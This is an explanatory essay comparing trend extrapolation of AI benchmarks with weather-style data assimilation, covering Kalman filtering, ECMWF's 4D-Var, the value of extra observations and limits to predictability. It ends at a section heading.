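# Forecasting AI progress: more data, or structural models corrected by data as in weather prediction

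## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

AI forecasting means estimating what AI systems will be able to do by a given date. The most common method starts from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Forecasters plot the scores of successive models against their release dates, fit a curve and extend it to future dates. Other forecasters start from the inputs to AI development. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for the research organisation RAND, describes "compute-centric" models, which project computing power and the efficiency of algorithms and use these projections to estimate when a given capability will arrive.

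Weather centres run a physics-based model of the atmosphere and keep correcting it with observations. The question is whether AI forecasts would improve more from longer and denser benchmark records, or from a similar approach, in which forecasters model what drives progress and correct the model as results arrive.

People in the field already disagree about this. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) argues that extrapolating from past results often works better for tasks that AI systems already do passably, while reasoning from basic quantities, such as the computing power of the human brain, works much better for tasks they cannot do at all. Its strongest evidence is a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could and could not do. The table omits programming, mathematics and image generation, so a forecaster who looks only at current abilities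 can miss whole categories of tasks. This does not show that reasoning from basic quantities produces accurate numbers.

### A cooling room

Suppose the heating in a house goes off at ten in the evening, when the living room is 20 degrees warmer than the air outside, and the outdoor temperature stays constant. At eleven the difference is 18 degrees, and at midnight it is 16.2. How warm will the room be at eight in the morning?

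Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past values and extending it without modeling what causes them. A straight line through the three readings puts the room about 1 degree above the outdoor temperature at eight. By nine, the line puts the room below the outdoor temperature, which makes no sense.

A structural model computes the future from causes. Here the cause is heat leaking through the walls, and the leak is proportional to the difference in temperature, so the difference shrinks by the same fraction every hour:

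x(next hour) = a × x(now), with a = 0.9

The lecture notes *Kalman filtering* (Bretherton, 2015) use this equation as the simplest possible model. It puts the room 7 degrees above the outdoor temperature at eight.

Extrapolation also gives 7 degrees if the forecaster fits an exponential curve instead of a straight line, so the choice of curve can depend on an unstated theory of causes. The two methods differ when circumstances change. If the heating comes back on at five, the modeller adds a term for the heater, but the curve-fitter has no way to include it.

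The state is the set of quantities that describe the system at one moment, and the model uses it to compute the state at the next moment. In this model the state is the single number x, though a better model would include the temperature of the walls, which store heat. The number a is a parameter. The heater and the outdoor weather are forcing, meaning influences from outside the system. An observation is a thermometer reading, which can differ from the state because the thermometer may hang next to a draughty window. Modellers therefore need a rule for what the thermometer should read for a given state. Fowler (2024), in *Building blocks of Data assimilation*, calls this rule the observation operator.

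Data assimilation combines these pieces in a repeating cycle. The model produces a first guess of the present state from the previous state, the parameters and the forcing. The forecaster compares that guess with the new observations, moves it part of the way towards them, and runs the model forward from the corrected state. Dance, of the University of Reading, explains that the size of this correction depends on how much confidence each source of information deserves.

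### What AI forecasters can observe

No instrument measures AI progress directly. A structural model might define the state of AI progress as the computing power in use, the efficiency of algorithms and the amount of research effort. Forecasters have several imperfect, indirect measures of progress and some estimates of these three quantities.

A benchmark score is usually the share of questions or tasks that a model gets right. Sarma and colleagues report that the best scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% by 2024, close to the roughly 90% that human experts score. That left little room for the test to measure further progress. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) treats each score as dependent on the model, the version of the test, the prompting, the computing budget and the judge, so a score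 can change while the model stays the same.

The task time horizon comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It measures how long skilled people take on tasks that a model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. METR times people on tasks, mostly in software, fits a curve of the model's success against those times, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks.

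The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for each model, which the research group Epoch AI estimates from the model's results on many benchmarks. Overlaps between the benchmarks allow an old model to be compared with a new one even if they share no test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a common scale of this kind and acknowledges that extending its trend "doesn't account for the drivers of the trend".

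Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. A model trained with ten times the computation and algorithms three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute. Effective compute is an input, so it is part of a structural model's state rather than one of the test results.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a language model predicts unseen text before further training, so lower is better. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed using it to compare AI companies. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it does not capture the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from rewards. Models with about the same loss can differ widely in capability. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had similar losses but capability scores of 127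 and 149, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

### Four ways for a forecast to go wrong

Fowler lists sources of error in a weather model's first guess, including the initial conditions, the equations, the parameters and the external forcing. For AI, a slightly coarser division is enough: the starting state, the parameters, the form of the model, and future events that no present data contains.

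A forecast can be wrong because the starting state was measured wrongly. If the room was really 21 degrees warmer than outdoors at ten o'clock but the measured difference was 20, the forecast for eight in the morning is wrong by about a third of a degree. More or better readings directly reduce this kind of error, so this is where the demand for more data is most clearly right.

A wrong parameter causes a larger error here. If the true value of a is 0.95 and the forecaster uses 0.9, the room at eight is 12 degrees warmer than outdoors instead of the predicted 7, even though the forecaster had the starting temperature exactly right. More data can quickly fix this too, because the two values of a already imply temperatures 2.6 degrees apart by one in the morning. But the forecaster can only estimate the effect of something from data in which it varies, so a year of hourly readings from an unheated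 room is no help in estimating how much the heater warms it.

AI records have the same kind of gap. Costa assembled public data on 62 AI systems and found an estimate of training computation for 43 of them and a task time horizon for 26, but only seven had both. That leaves seven data points for estimating how much a given increase in computation raises capability. Another hundred benchmark scores for models whose training computation is unknown would not add to that number.

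When data cannot settle a parameter, the modeller has to assume a value, and the forecast can depend mostly on that assumption. Erdil estimated a 20% chance that researchers would find a good enough training algorithm by 2030, then halved it in case his model was wrong, and then argued that other considerations push it back up. To get the 20%, he assumed that the search might need anywhere from the amount of computation the field had already used, at most 10^30 operations, to 10^45, a ceiling he derived from the physical limits on evolution. He treated each power of ten in that range as equally likely. He expected the computation used to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which covers three of the fifteen powers of ten. With a ceiling of 10^35, the same arithmetic gives 60%. His reason for choosing 10^45 supports it only as an upper bound, but the estimate depends heavily on it.

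The form of the model is wrong when a cause is missing or the equation has the wrong shape. Suppose the sun shines into the room from seven in the morning and the model leaves this out. The omission shows up only when the morning readings come in, all warmer than forecast. More data can reveal the error in this way, but someone still has to work out what is missing and add it to the model. A forecaster who only re-estimates a from the morning's data will get a value closer to 1, fit the morning fairly well, and then forecast the following night too warm.

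If someone opens a window at three in the morning, the room's temperature will change in a way that midnight readings can't predict, however many thermometers are in the room. A forecaster can only give such events a probability and widen the range of outcomes. Sarma and colleagues criticize trend extrapolation on these grounds, because it assumes continuity and so cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. A structural model does no better unless it includes the cause of the break and some sign of that cause is already visible.

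OpenAI's pretraining loss recently showed a trend break, a lasting change in the level or slope of a trend. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the loss figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Twice as many measurements from before the break would only have made the estimate of 0.022 more precise. A model of causes could have done better only if the causes were observable in 2025, and the loss figures alone don't show whether they were.

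### What one more observation is worth

With the Kalman filter, a rule engineers use, we can calculate how much extra data improves the estimate of the starting state. The version for a single variable needs only school algebra.

On another night, the model gives a temperature 18 degrees above outdoors. Its error variance, the average squared error, is 4, which corresponds to a typical error of 2 degrees. A thermometer reads 15, with an error variance of 1. Give the reading a weight w and the model the remaining 1 − w. If the two errors are independent, the variance of the combined estimate is

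w² × 1 + (1 − w)² × 4

and this is smallest at w = 0.8. In general the best weight on the observation is the model's variance divided by the sum of the two variances, here 4/(4 + 1). The combined estimate is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 18 = 15.6 degrees, and its variance is 0.8. That is better than the thermometer alone, so even a poor model has added something.

A second thermometer, as accurate as the first and independent of it, improves an estimate whose variance is already down to 0.8. Its reading gets a weight of 0.8/1.8, or 0.44, and lowers the variance to 0.44. That is a reduction of 0.36, compared with 3.2 from the first reading. Returns diminish because the inverses of the variances add up. Their total starts at 0.25 and each thermometer adds 1, so each new reading increases the total by a smaller proportion.

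| Number of readings | Variance if all errors are independent | Variance if half of each reading's error variance is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.44 |

The right-hand column describes thermometers that share a fault, such as bad factory calibration. Averaging removes each thermometer's individual error but not the shared one, so an unlimited number of them is exactly as informative as two independent thermometers. A forecaster who doesn't know about the fault will also be overconfident, because treating ten readings as independent gives a variance of 0.10 when the true figure is 0.53. Fowler notes that when weather centres suspect that errors at neighbouring points are correlated, they commonly discard observations until only uncorrelated ones remain.

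The formula also fails when the model is biased, because it assumes that errors average out to zero. If the model runs 3 degrees too warm on average, on top of its usual scatter, the combined estimate will be too warm by a fifth of that, 0.6 degrees, and its average squared error will rise to 0.8 + 0.6² = 1.16. This is worse than using the thermometer alone, which has an average squared error of 1, but the formula still gives 0.8. A careful forecaster will notice if readings keep falling below the first guess, but can't tell from this alone whether the model or the thermometer is at fault.

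So far we have estimated only the current temperature, but a forecast must also estimate later ones. In the lecture slide *Toy temperature analysis cycle (Kalman Filter)*, the variance of the next forecast combines the variance inherited from the error in the corrected state with the variance the model adds. Suppose the room model adds a variance of 1 every hour. Ten hours ahead, the forecast has a variance of 4.72 with one thermometer and 4.68 with two. The second thermometer barely improves the forecast at that range, and money spent on a better model of the walls would improve it far more. The thermometer helps so little because errors in the starting state shrink over time in a cooling room. In the atmosphere they grow, so an accurate starting state is much more valuable. Errors could also grow in a model in which better AI speeds up AI research.

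Shared error is a practical worry for records of AI progress. Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit, 52 (73.2%) come from METR's measurements of task time horizons. These share tasks, procedures and fitting methods, so they are not independent.

Measurement errors can matter more for estimating the current level of AI ability than for estimating its growth rate. METR's task time horizons are based on how long people take to do the tasks, and METR treats these times as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026) examined the times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong. A systematic error in them, as large as the spread between individual people, would raise or lower every time horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested. This is expected, since a factor common to all the measurements changes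 their level but not their growth rate. If METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks, however, the error would grow with difficulty and distort the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test for that, and asked METR for the data.

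## How a weather centre combines a model with observations

European states founded the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) in 1975 to produce ten-day forecasts. It combines a model with observations to estimate the state of the whole atmosphere, as the Kalman filter did for one room. Its model divides the air into a grid and computes changes in wind, pressure, density and temperature from the equations of fluid motion and heat. It uses approximate formulas for anything smaller than a grid cell, such as a small cloud. *The convergence of machine learning and data assimilation in Earth system science* (Arcucci, Healy and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of variables in such a system's state at around a billion.

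### One forecast cycle

A cycle covers 12 hours of weather, say from 09:00 to 21:00. It begins with a short forecast from the previous cycle's corrected state. This forecast is the first guess for every variable at every moment in those 12 hours.

*From space to forecast* (Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ECMWF receives about 800 million observations a day and makes about 60 million of them available to its forecasting system after quality control. Most come from around 90 satellite instruments, and the rest come from weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys.

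ECMWF leaves out more than nine-tenths of the observations it receives, and its scientists differ on how much that matters. In *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015) wrote that the 5–10% of satellite data then in use held most of the information for a given forecast. In *Data Assimilation*, a 2025 lecture at ECMWF, Bonavita said that about 5% of observations were in use and asked whether the unused remainder is now the bigger problem.

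The software sorts the observations into half-hour slots. For each observation, it computes the value that the first guess implies for that instrument, place and time. It then adjusts the state at 09:00 until the 12-hour run from that state fits the observations as well as possible without straying too far from the first guess. Meteorologists call the corrected state the analysis. The model then forecasts about two weeks ahead from the analysis. Dance notes that ECMWF's learned weather model, the AIFS, also needs an analysis to start from.

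A single analysis doesn't show how large its error is likely to be, so ECMWF runs the procedure in parallel for an ensemble. For each member, it randomly changes the observations, sea surface temperatures and model physics by about as much as it expects them to be wrong. The state is least certain where the members' analyses differ most. The ensemble had 10 members in 2013 and, according to Bonavita's slides, 50 by 2025. ECMWF uses it to start its ensemble forecasts and to decide how much weight to give the first guess in the next cycle. *Fifty years of data assimilation at ECMWF* (2025) explains that ECMWF previously used fixed long-term averages for that weight, which were often wrong in fast-changing weather such as a developing cyclone.

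With two cycles a day, a weather centre makes about 730 corrections a year, and each one tests a short forecast against millions of measurements. Bauer and colleagues call this daily checking a fundamental advantage over many other sciences. Someone who forecasts AI capabilities once a year, one year ahead, gets one test a year.

### The 4D-Var calculation

Since 1997 ECMWF has computed its analysis with 4D-Var, short for four-dimensional variational data assimilation. The method searches for the starting state x that makes a single number, the cost, as small as possible:

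J(x) = ½ (x − f)ᵀ B⁻¹ (x − f) + ½ Σₜ [yₜ − Hₜ(Mₜ(x))]ᵀ Rₜ⁻¹ [yₜ − Hₜ(Mₜ(x))]

This is the cost function in Bocquet (2023), in *IA et prévision numérique du temps*, with the model written out separately. It looks worse than it is. With one variable and one reading it shrinks to the earlier thermometer example, where the first guess was 18 degrees with an error variance of 4 and the reading was 15 with an error variance of 1:

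J(x) = ½ (x − 18)² / 4 + ½ (15 − x)² / 1

The penalty is 4.5 for keeping the first guess and 1.125 for adopting the reading. It reaches its minimum, 0.9, at 15.6 degrees, which is also the Kalman filter estimate.

In the full version, x, f and y are long lists of numbers. The first half of the formula measures how far x departs from the first guess, f. B is a table describing the errors that forecasters expect in f. It holds the error variance of each variable and the covariance of each pair, which measures how much their errors tend to vary together. Because of B, a departure adds a lot to the formula's value where the first guess is usually accurate and little where it is usually poor. For a billion variables the table has 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store, so weather centres approximate it.

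The second half measures the misfit to the observations, yₜ, at each time t. Mₜ runs the model from the start of the 12 hours to time t, so the calculation compares a 3 p.m. reading with the model's weather at 3 p.m. ECMWF's previous method, 3D-Var, lacked this step and treated all observations as simultaneous. Hₜ is the observation operator, which converts the model's state into what the instrument would record. Rₜ is the table of observation errors, in which Bocquet includes instrument error, flaws in Hₜ, and the mismatch between a reading taken at one spot and a model that cannot represent anything smaller than its grid cells.

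In this form the calculation treats the model as exact for 12 hours. A variant, weak-constraint 4D-Var, allows the state to depart from the model at every step and adds a cost for doing so:

½ Σₜ [xₜ − M(xₜ₋₁)]ᵀ Qₜ⁻¹ [xₜ − M(xₜ₋₁)]

Here M advances the state by one step, and Q is a table of the errors the forecaster expects the model to make in that step. If the model is poor, Q has to be large, and a noon observation then has less effect on the 6 p.m. estimate.

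To find the minimum, ECMWF uses an adjoint, a program that works backwards through the model and computes in one pass how the function being minimised responds to every starting variable. Changing a billion variables one at a time would take a billion model runs. Searching with the full model would still be too slow, so most of the search uses a simplified, linear version on a coarser grid, with occasional runs of the full model to keep it accurate.

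### What an instrument would see

Satellites cannot measure air temperature directly. Most of the relevant instruments measure radiation, and the observation operator computes how much radiation should reach the satellite at a given wavelength if the model's temperatures and humidities are right. Radio occultation measures how much the atmosphere bends the signal of a navigation satellite such as GPS. Its operator uses the model's pressure, temperature and water vapour at each level to compute how strongly the air there refracts radio waves, then adds up the bending along the signal's path.

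The calculation goes from the state to the reading because the reverse has no unique answer. Many different temperature profiles produce the same radiation.

Weather centres used to convert the radiation measured by satellites into temperature profiles, filling the gaps with climate averages or other prior estimates, and then assimilate the profiles as if a balloon had measured them. According to ECMWF, the effect on forecasts at most centres was neutral at best. The conversion introduced errors that varied with the weather and were shared by neighbouring profiles, so centres could not weight the profiles properly. Variational methods allowed them to assimilate the radiation measurements directly.

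Bauer and colleagues date the breakthrough to around 1999. From then on, forecasts for the southern hemisphere, which has few weather balloons and stations, caught up with those for the northern hemisphere. New satellites also arrived in those years, so the change of method was probably not the only cause. But before the change, adding more satellite data of this kind had improved forecasts little or not at all at most centres.

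An AI forecaster who wanted to assimilate benchmark results would need an observation operator too, a formula that predicts the score from the amount of computation and the efficiency of the algorithms. Costa's audit showed that the data for fitting such a formula are scarce.

### How information reaches places without instruments

With 60 million usable observations a day, a 12-hour cycle has about 30 million, or one for every 33 variables. The rest of the information has to come from the model and the error table B.

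Suppose the first guess has an error variance of 4 in each of two towns, and a covariance of 2 between their errors. Only the first town has a thermometer, with an error variance of 1, and it reads 3 degrees below the first guess. The correction lowers the first town's estimate by 4/(4 + 1) of the difference, or 2.4 degrees. It lowers the second town's estimate by 2/(4 + 1), or 1.2 degrees, although nobody measured anything there, and reduces the second town's error variance from 4 to 3.2. But if a mountain range separates the towns and the true covariance is zero, the same correction raises the second town's error variance to 4.8, which is worse than leaving its first guess uncorrected.

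4D-Var can also use observations of one variable to correct another, because the model links them over time. Suppose one satellite observes a patch of moist air at ten o'clock, and another observes it at one o'clock, 30 km east of where the model had moved it. A wind 10 km/h stronger would remove the discrepancy, so 4D-Var can correct the wind from observations of humidity. Bonavita describes work at ECMWF on getting stratospheric winds from ozone in a similar way.

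Over several days, the effects of a correction can travel much further. In February 2014, a six-day forecast for Europe had large errors. Bauer and colleagues traced them back along an atmospheric wave to the tropical eastern Pacific, where there were few wind measurements. They reran the forecast while holding the model close to the analysis in that area only, which removed about half of the error over Europe.

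All of this requires a model whose variables vary together roughly as the real ones do. Bonavita cites a 2025 experiment in which Slivinski and colleagues ran several learned weather models in an assimilation cycle that used only surface pressure observations. The runs either broke down numerically after two to four weeks or went badly wrong.

An ensemble Kalman filter estimates the covariances from an ensemble of perhaps 50 forecasts, each started from a slightly different state. If the forecasts that are warmer in the first town also tend to be warmer in the second, the covariance is positive. The forecaster then corrects every forecast with the same kind of weighting as above. The filter needs no adjoint, which saves years of programming, and its covariances change with the weather. In its basic form, it pauses the model when observations arrive, corrects the forecasts and restarts them,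 whereas 4D-Var fits one continuous 12-hour run to all the observations at once.

The ensemble's weakness is its small number of members. With 50 members, two unrelated variables will typically show a correlation of about 0.14 by chance, and with 10 members about 0.33. A distant thermometer would then add noise to the estimate, and the noise from millions of such observations would add up. Forecasters therefore cut off correlations beyond a certain distance and widen the ensemble when its spread is too small. Many centres now combine the two approaches. ECMWF, for example, takes error estimates for 4D-Var from its ensemble.

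### Where the gain in skill came from

According to Bauer and colleagues, the accuracy of forecasts for three to ten days ahead has improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. They judge accuracy by forecasts of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly 5 km up. They correlate the forecast departures from the normal height with the actual departures, and count a correlation above 60% as useful.

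Improvements in weather forecasts are credited to better physics, better use of observations, ensembles, and computers whose power grew about tenfold every five years. These causes are hard to separate because a better model produces a first guess closer to the observations, which lets the centre use more of them and so improves the next forecast.

Some years' weather is easier to predict than others', which can also hide or exaggerate progress in forecasting. ECMWF's scores seemed to stall between mid-2011 and mid-2012. *An evaluation of recent performance of ECMWF's forecasts* (Thorpe, Bauer and colleagues, 2013) compared them with the scores of forecasts from ERA-Interim, a reanalysis system whose model and assimilation method ECMWF had frozen. The frozen system's scores fell over the same months, which suggests that the weather had become harder to predict. The current system's lead had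 grown, so its forecasts were still improving.

*Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system* (Källén and Magnusson, 2013) uses the same frozen system to separate the causes of forecast improvement over 30 years. Only the supply of observations to that system changed, so any improvement in its forecasts had to come from the observations. To estimate the other contributions, the paper uses a simple equation for how forecast errors grow. It concludes that improvements to the model contributed most, that better starting states made a large contribution around 2000, and that additional observations mattered less.

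They note that all the ERA-Interim forecasts date from the satellite era, which weakens the result on observations. The comparison can therefore show how much later additions to the observations improved forecasts, but not how much the arrival of satellites did. It also covers only the middle of the atmosphere outside the tropics.

*Dependence on initial conditions versus model formulations for medium-range forecast error variations* (Magnusson, Chen and colleagues, 2019) summarises Magnusson and Källén's full 2013 study a little differently, as finding that the model and the starting state made similar contributions to the improvement in forecasts. By either account, the growing number of observations did not produce most of the improvement by itself.

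Magnusson and colleagues also ran their own experiment, swapping models and starting states. They used forecasts from ECMWF, the US weather service and a third model from the US laboratory GFDL, which could start from either centre's analysis. They compared forecasts from every fifth day for a year from August 2015, and checked them against the UK Met Office's analysis to avoid favouring any of the systems.

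| Model | Starting state | Typical error 5–7 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | ECMWF | Lower |
| GFDL | ECMWF | Lower, with no significant difference from ECMWF's model |
| GFDL | US weather service | Significantly higher |
| US weather service | US weather service | Significantly higher |

At this range, the GFDL model was about as good as ECMWF's when both used ECMWF's starting state. The choice of model mattered more for systematic errors, such as a gradual drift towards pressure heights that are too low. ECMWF's model also had smaller errors than GFDL's in the first two or three days from the same starting state.

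This is consistent with Källén and Magnusson's finding that the model contributed most. They studied how one centre improved over three decades, while the swap compares modern systems in a single year. A better starting state also comes partly from a better model, since ECMWF uses its own model to compute the first guess and fit the observations.

### What extra observations add

New satellites cost billions of pounds, as Dance points out, so weather centres test what each type of instrument contributes. The standard method is to run the system twice over the same past weeks, once with the instrument's data and once without, and compare the forecasts. Modigliani and colleagues report that in such tests microwave radiation measurements and radio occultation are particularly important for large-scale temperature and humidity. The tests also show that a lack of wind data still makes forecasts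 less accurate, as did the measurements from Aeolus, a wind-measuring satellite that spent four years in orbit. Weather centres can also use the adjoint to estimate how much each observation reduced the forecast error, which takes less computing because they don't have to rerun the system.

Radio occultation is the best-documented case of what more data of one kind adds. Harnisch, Healy and colleagues (2013), in *Scaling of GNSS radio occultation impact with observation number*, put it at only 2–3% of the roughly 10 million observations that ECMWF then assimilated every 12 hours. It is valuable because it picks out thin layers of air that the radiation instruments blur together, and because it needs no correction for bias, so ECMWF can use it to correct the biases of other instruments. It corresponds to a new reading in the earlier table of thermometers that does not share the others' fault.

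Bauer, Radnóti and colleagues reran ECMWF's system for the summer of 2008 with 0, 5, 33, 67 and 100% of the available radio occultation data. The full set was about 2,450 profiles a day, each a series of measurements from the upper atmosphere downwards. Increasing the data from 67% to 100% still improved the forecasts. In the tropics, the full set reduced the error in one-day temperature forecasts by less than 5% in the lower atmosphere and by more than 5% in the stratosphere.

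To find out what many more profiles would add, Harnisch and colleagues had to simulate them. They treated ECMWF's past analyses as the true weather, computed the bending that satellites would have measured, and added random errors. They then assimilated between 2,000 and 128,000 of these profiles a day for six weeks of 2008, alongside the real observations from all other instruments. They measured the benefit by how much the spread of a 10-member ensemble shrank compared with a run without radio occultation data.

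With 16,000 profiles a day, the uncertainty of upper-air temperatures fell by 20–30% in the northern hemisphere, 25–35% in the tropics and 30–40% in the southern hemisphere, where balloons are scarcer. Below about 5 km, the uncertainty fell by less than 5% in the northern hemisphere and less than 10% elsewhere. The 16,000 profiles gave at least about half the benefit of 128,000, so each of the other 112,000 added, on average, no more than about a seventh as much as each of the first 16,000. For temperatures high in the atmosphere, the benefit also faded over the five days of the forecasts, as other sources of error became dominant.

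The curve flattened but never became level, and Harnisch and colleagues warn against reading much into that. Their calculation assumes independent errors, so, as with the thermometers, every extra observation reduces the computed uncertainty, even if it only repeats another. To test whether the extra profiles added information, they assimilated 64,000 profiles and assigned each one twice the usual error variance. If the extra profiles had only repeated the others, this should have worked no better than 32,000 profiles with the usual variance. It worked better, so the extra profiles did contain new information.

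The simulated profiles came from ECMWF's own analyses, so they held no new information about the real weather. As Harnisch and colleagues added them, the forecasts from the ensemble's average got worse. The ensemble's spread still shrank, which on its own would have suggested that the forecasts had improved.

Weather centres also leave some observations unused until their models can handle them. For about 25 years ECMWF did not use observations to correct humidity in the stratosphere. Its starting states were too moist there, and because water vapour radiates heat, the forecasts drifted too cold. In 2025 Bonavita reported that restoring the correction greatly reduced the errors in humidity and temperature. He attributed this to error estimates from the ensemble and a finer vertical grid as well as to better observations. ECMWF listed better forecasts of temperature and humidity in the layer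 just below the stratosphere among the improvements in its May 2026 system upgrade.

Clouds are a similar case. Weather centres used to discard satellite readings from cloudy and rainy areas because their models represented clouds too poorly, but these readings are now among ECMWF's most valuable. On 10 June 2026 ECMWF began using data from the cloud radar on the EarthCARE satellite, which it described as a world first for a global forecasting system. ECMWF's *New observations April* (2026) reports that the radar mainly improves estimates of the height of clouds and rain and of winds in the lower atmosphere. ECMWF writes that it could not have assimilated data from EarthCARE's laser instrument without years of work on the cloud physics in 4D-Var.

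## How far ahead weather can be predicted

Errors in the starting state fade in the cooling room but grow in the atmosphere, until the forecast is no closer to the real weather than a random day from the same season. The lead time at which this happens is called the predictability horizon. The potential benefit of better observations depends on how much a more accurate starting state extends this horizon.

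### Why small errors grow

In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, Lorenz (1963) studied systems of equations, including a simple model of convection, whose values stay within fixed bounds but never settle into a repeating cycle. He found that slightly different starting states in such systems can develop into considerably different ones, although the equations contain no randomness.

An even simpler rule shows the same sensitivity. It doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. Starting from 0.2, the rule gives 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and so on. Starting from 0.201, it gives almost the same numbers at first, but the gap doubles at every step. After nine steps, one sequence is at 0.4 and the other at 0.912. Starting from 0.2001, which is ten times closer to 0.2, delays a gap of that size by only a little over three steps.

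The delay follows a formula. If errors double every d days, dividing the starting error by k gains as many doubling times as there are doublings in k:

gain in days = d × log₂(k)

Cutting the initial error tenfold offsets 3.3 doublings. If errors double every three days, that extends the forecast by about ten days, and a second tenfold cut adds another ten. Each extra day requires a more accurate starting measurement than the last, but the formula sets no limit on how far ahead a forecast can reach.

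Lorenz (1982) pointed out that knowing the atmosphere is unstable is not enough to work out how soon the uncertainty in a forecast becomes large. Most estimates of that time come from running a model from two or more similar starting states and measuring how quickly the runs separate.

### Why the limit may be finite

In 1969 Lorenz argued that forecasters cannot keep extending their forecasts indefinitely, because d, the time errors take to double, is not constant. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains the argument. Errors in the position and strength of a low-pressure system double about every three days. Errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the eddies inside the clouds double faster still. These small errors also spread to larger scales, so they eventually spoil the forecast of the whole system.

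Palmer illustrates this with a model that forecasts seven days ahead from perfect observations, and whose only fault is the size of its grid boxes. Halving the boxes removes the error at the old smallest scale, but errors at the new smallest scale double twice as fast, so the gain is 3.5 days instead of seven. The next halving gains 1.75 days. The total is

7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

and no grid, however fine, gets past it. The seven days and the factor of two are round numbers for the sake of the example. Lorenz's claim is that the gains shrink quickly enough to have a finite sum.

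Whether forecasts have a fixed limit depends on how much energy the small motions carry. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) explain in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* that Lorenz's 1969 model gives a finite limit if energy falls off slowly towards smaller scales. If it falls off steeply enough, better observations could extend forecasts indefinitely. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's model is that it uses equations for two-dimensional flow while emphasising results for a slow fall-off. Meteorologists have therefore looked for the limit in full weather models, which compute the small motions and their energy directly.

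### What a near-perfect starting state would gain

Zhang and colleagues ran 20-day forecasts with ECMWF's model, which then had a 9 km grid, from three dates in December 2015 and three in June 2016. From each date they ran two ensembles of ten forecasts. The starting states differed by about as much as ECMWF's real uncertainty in one ensemble, and by a tenth of that in the other, which the researchers treated as nearly perfect. Every forecast used the same unaltered model, so only differences in their starting states could make them diverge.

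With today's uncertainty about the starting state, the forecasts took 10–12 days to differ about as much as they ever would. With a tenth of that uncertainty, they took 14–15 days. A forecast is usually considered useful while its correlation with the real pressure pattern is at least 60%. By that measure, forecasts stayed useful for about 10 days in the first case and 13–15 days in the second. Zhang and colleagues concluded that reducing the uncertainty tenfold could extend forecasts by up to five days.

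A cold spell in northern Europe in January 2016 shows how forecasts fail at the limit of predictability. The 15-day control forecast missed it. One of the forecasts that started from a nearly identical state predicted slightly above-normal temperatures in northern Europe and extreme cold over most of the United States.

To check that the result did not depend on ECMWF's model, the team also ran a US model with a 3 km grid, fine enough to represent large thunderstorms directly. They could run only one pair of ten-day simulations, but the two diverged at about the same rate as ECMWF's.

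By the formula, five days from a tenfold cut implies an effective doubling time of 5/3.3, or 1.5 days. That is half the three days that Palmer gives for low-pressure systems, so about half of the expected gain is missing. Zhang and colleagues also estimated the gain from smaller cuts, and the same calculation gives a different doubling time for each:

| Cut in the starting error | Gain in lead time | Doubling time this implies |
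|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 day | 3.1 days |
| 50% | 2 days | 2.0 days |
| 90% | Up to 5 days | Up to 1.5 days |

The gains are rounded, so the exact doubling times mean little. But the doubling times do get shorter, as expected from Lorenz's argument that the more accurate a forecast's starting conditions are, the faster the remaining errors grow.

The growth of error in these experiments fits a simple equation:

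dε/dt = (aε + b)(1 − ε)

Here ε is the error variance as a fraction of its maximum, and a is the rate at which errors in large weather systems grow. The term b represents error that keeps arriving from small scales such as thunderstorms, even if the starting state is exact. Suppose a is 0.5 per day, b is 0.001 per day, and today's starting variance is 1% of the maximum. These are round numbers, not the fitted ones. The equation then gives the number of days until the variance reaches half its maximum:

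| Starting error | Days with b = 0.001 | Days with b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 8.8 | 9.2 |
| A tenth of today's | 12.3 | 18.4 |
| A hundredth of today's | 12.4 | 27.6 |
| Zero | 12.4 | No limit |

If b is zero, every tenfold cut in the initial error extends the forecast range by 9.2 days, but with a tiny b, the first cut adds 3.5 days and the second about two hours. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with their fitted values, and estimated that further cuts after the first might add only hours or minutes.

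The forecast horizon also depends on size, with smaller weather features becoming unpredictable sooner. In the near-perfect runs, predictability ended in less than 3 days for features smaller than 200 km, less than 5 days for those below 400 km, and less than 10 days for those below 1,000 km. Individual thunderstorms therefore can't be forecast two weeks ahead, even if the large-scale pattern can.

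### The dispute over model error

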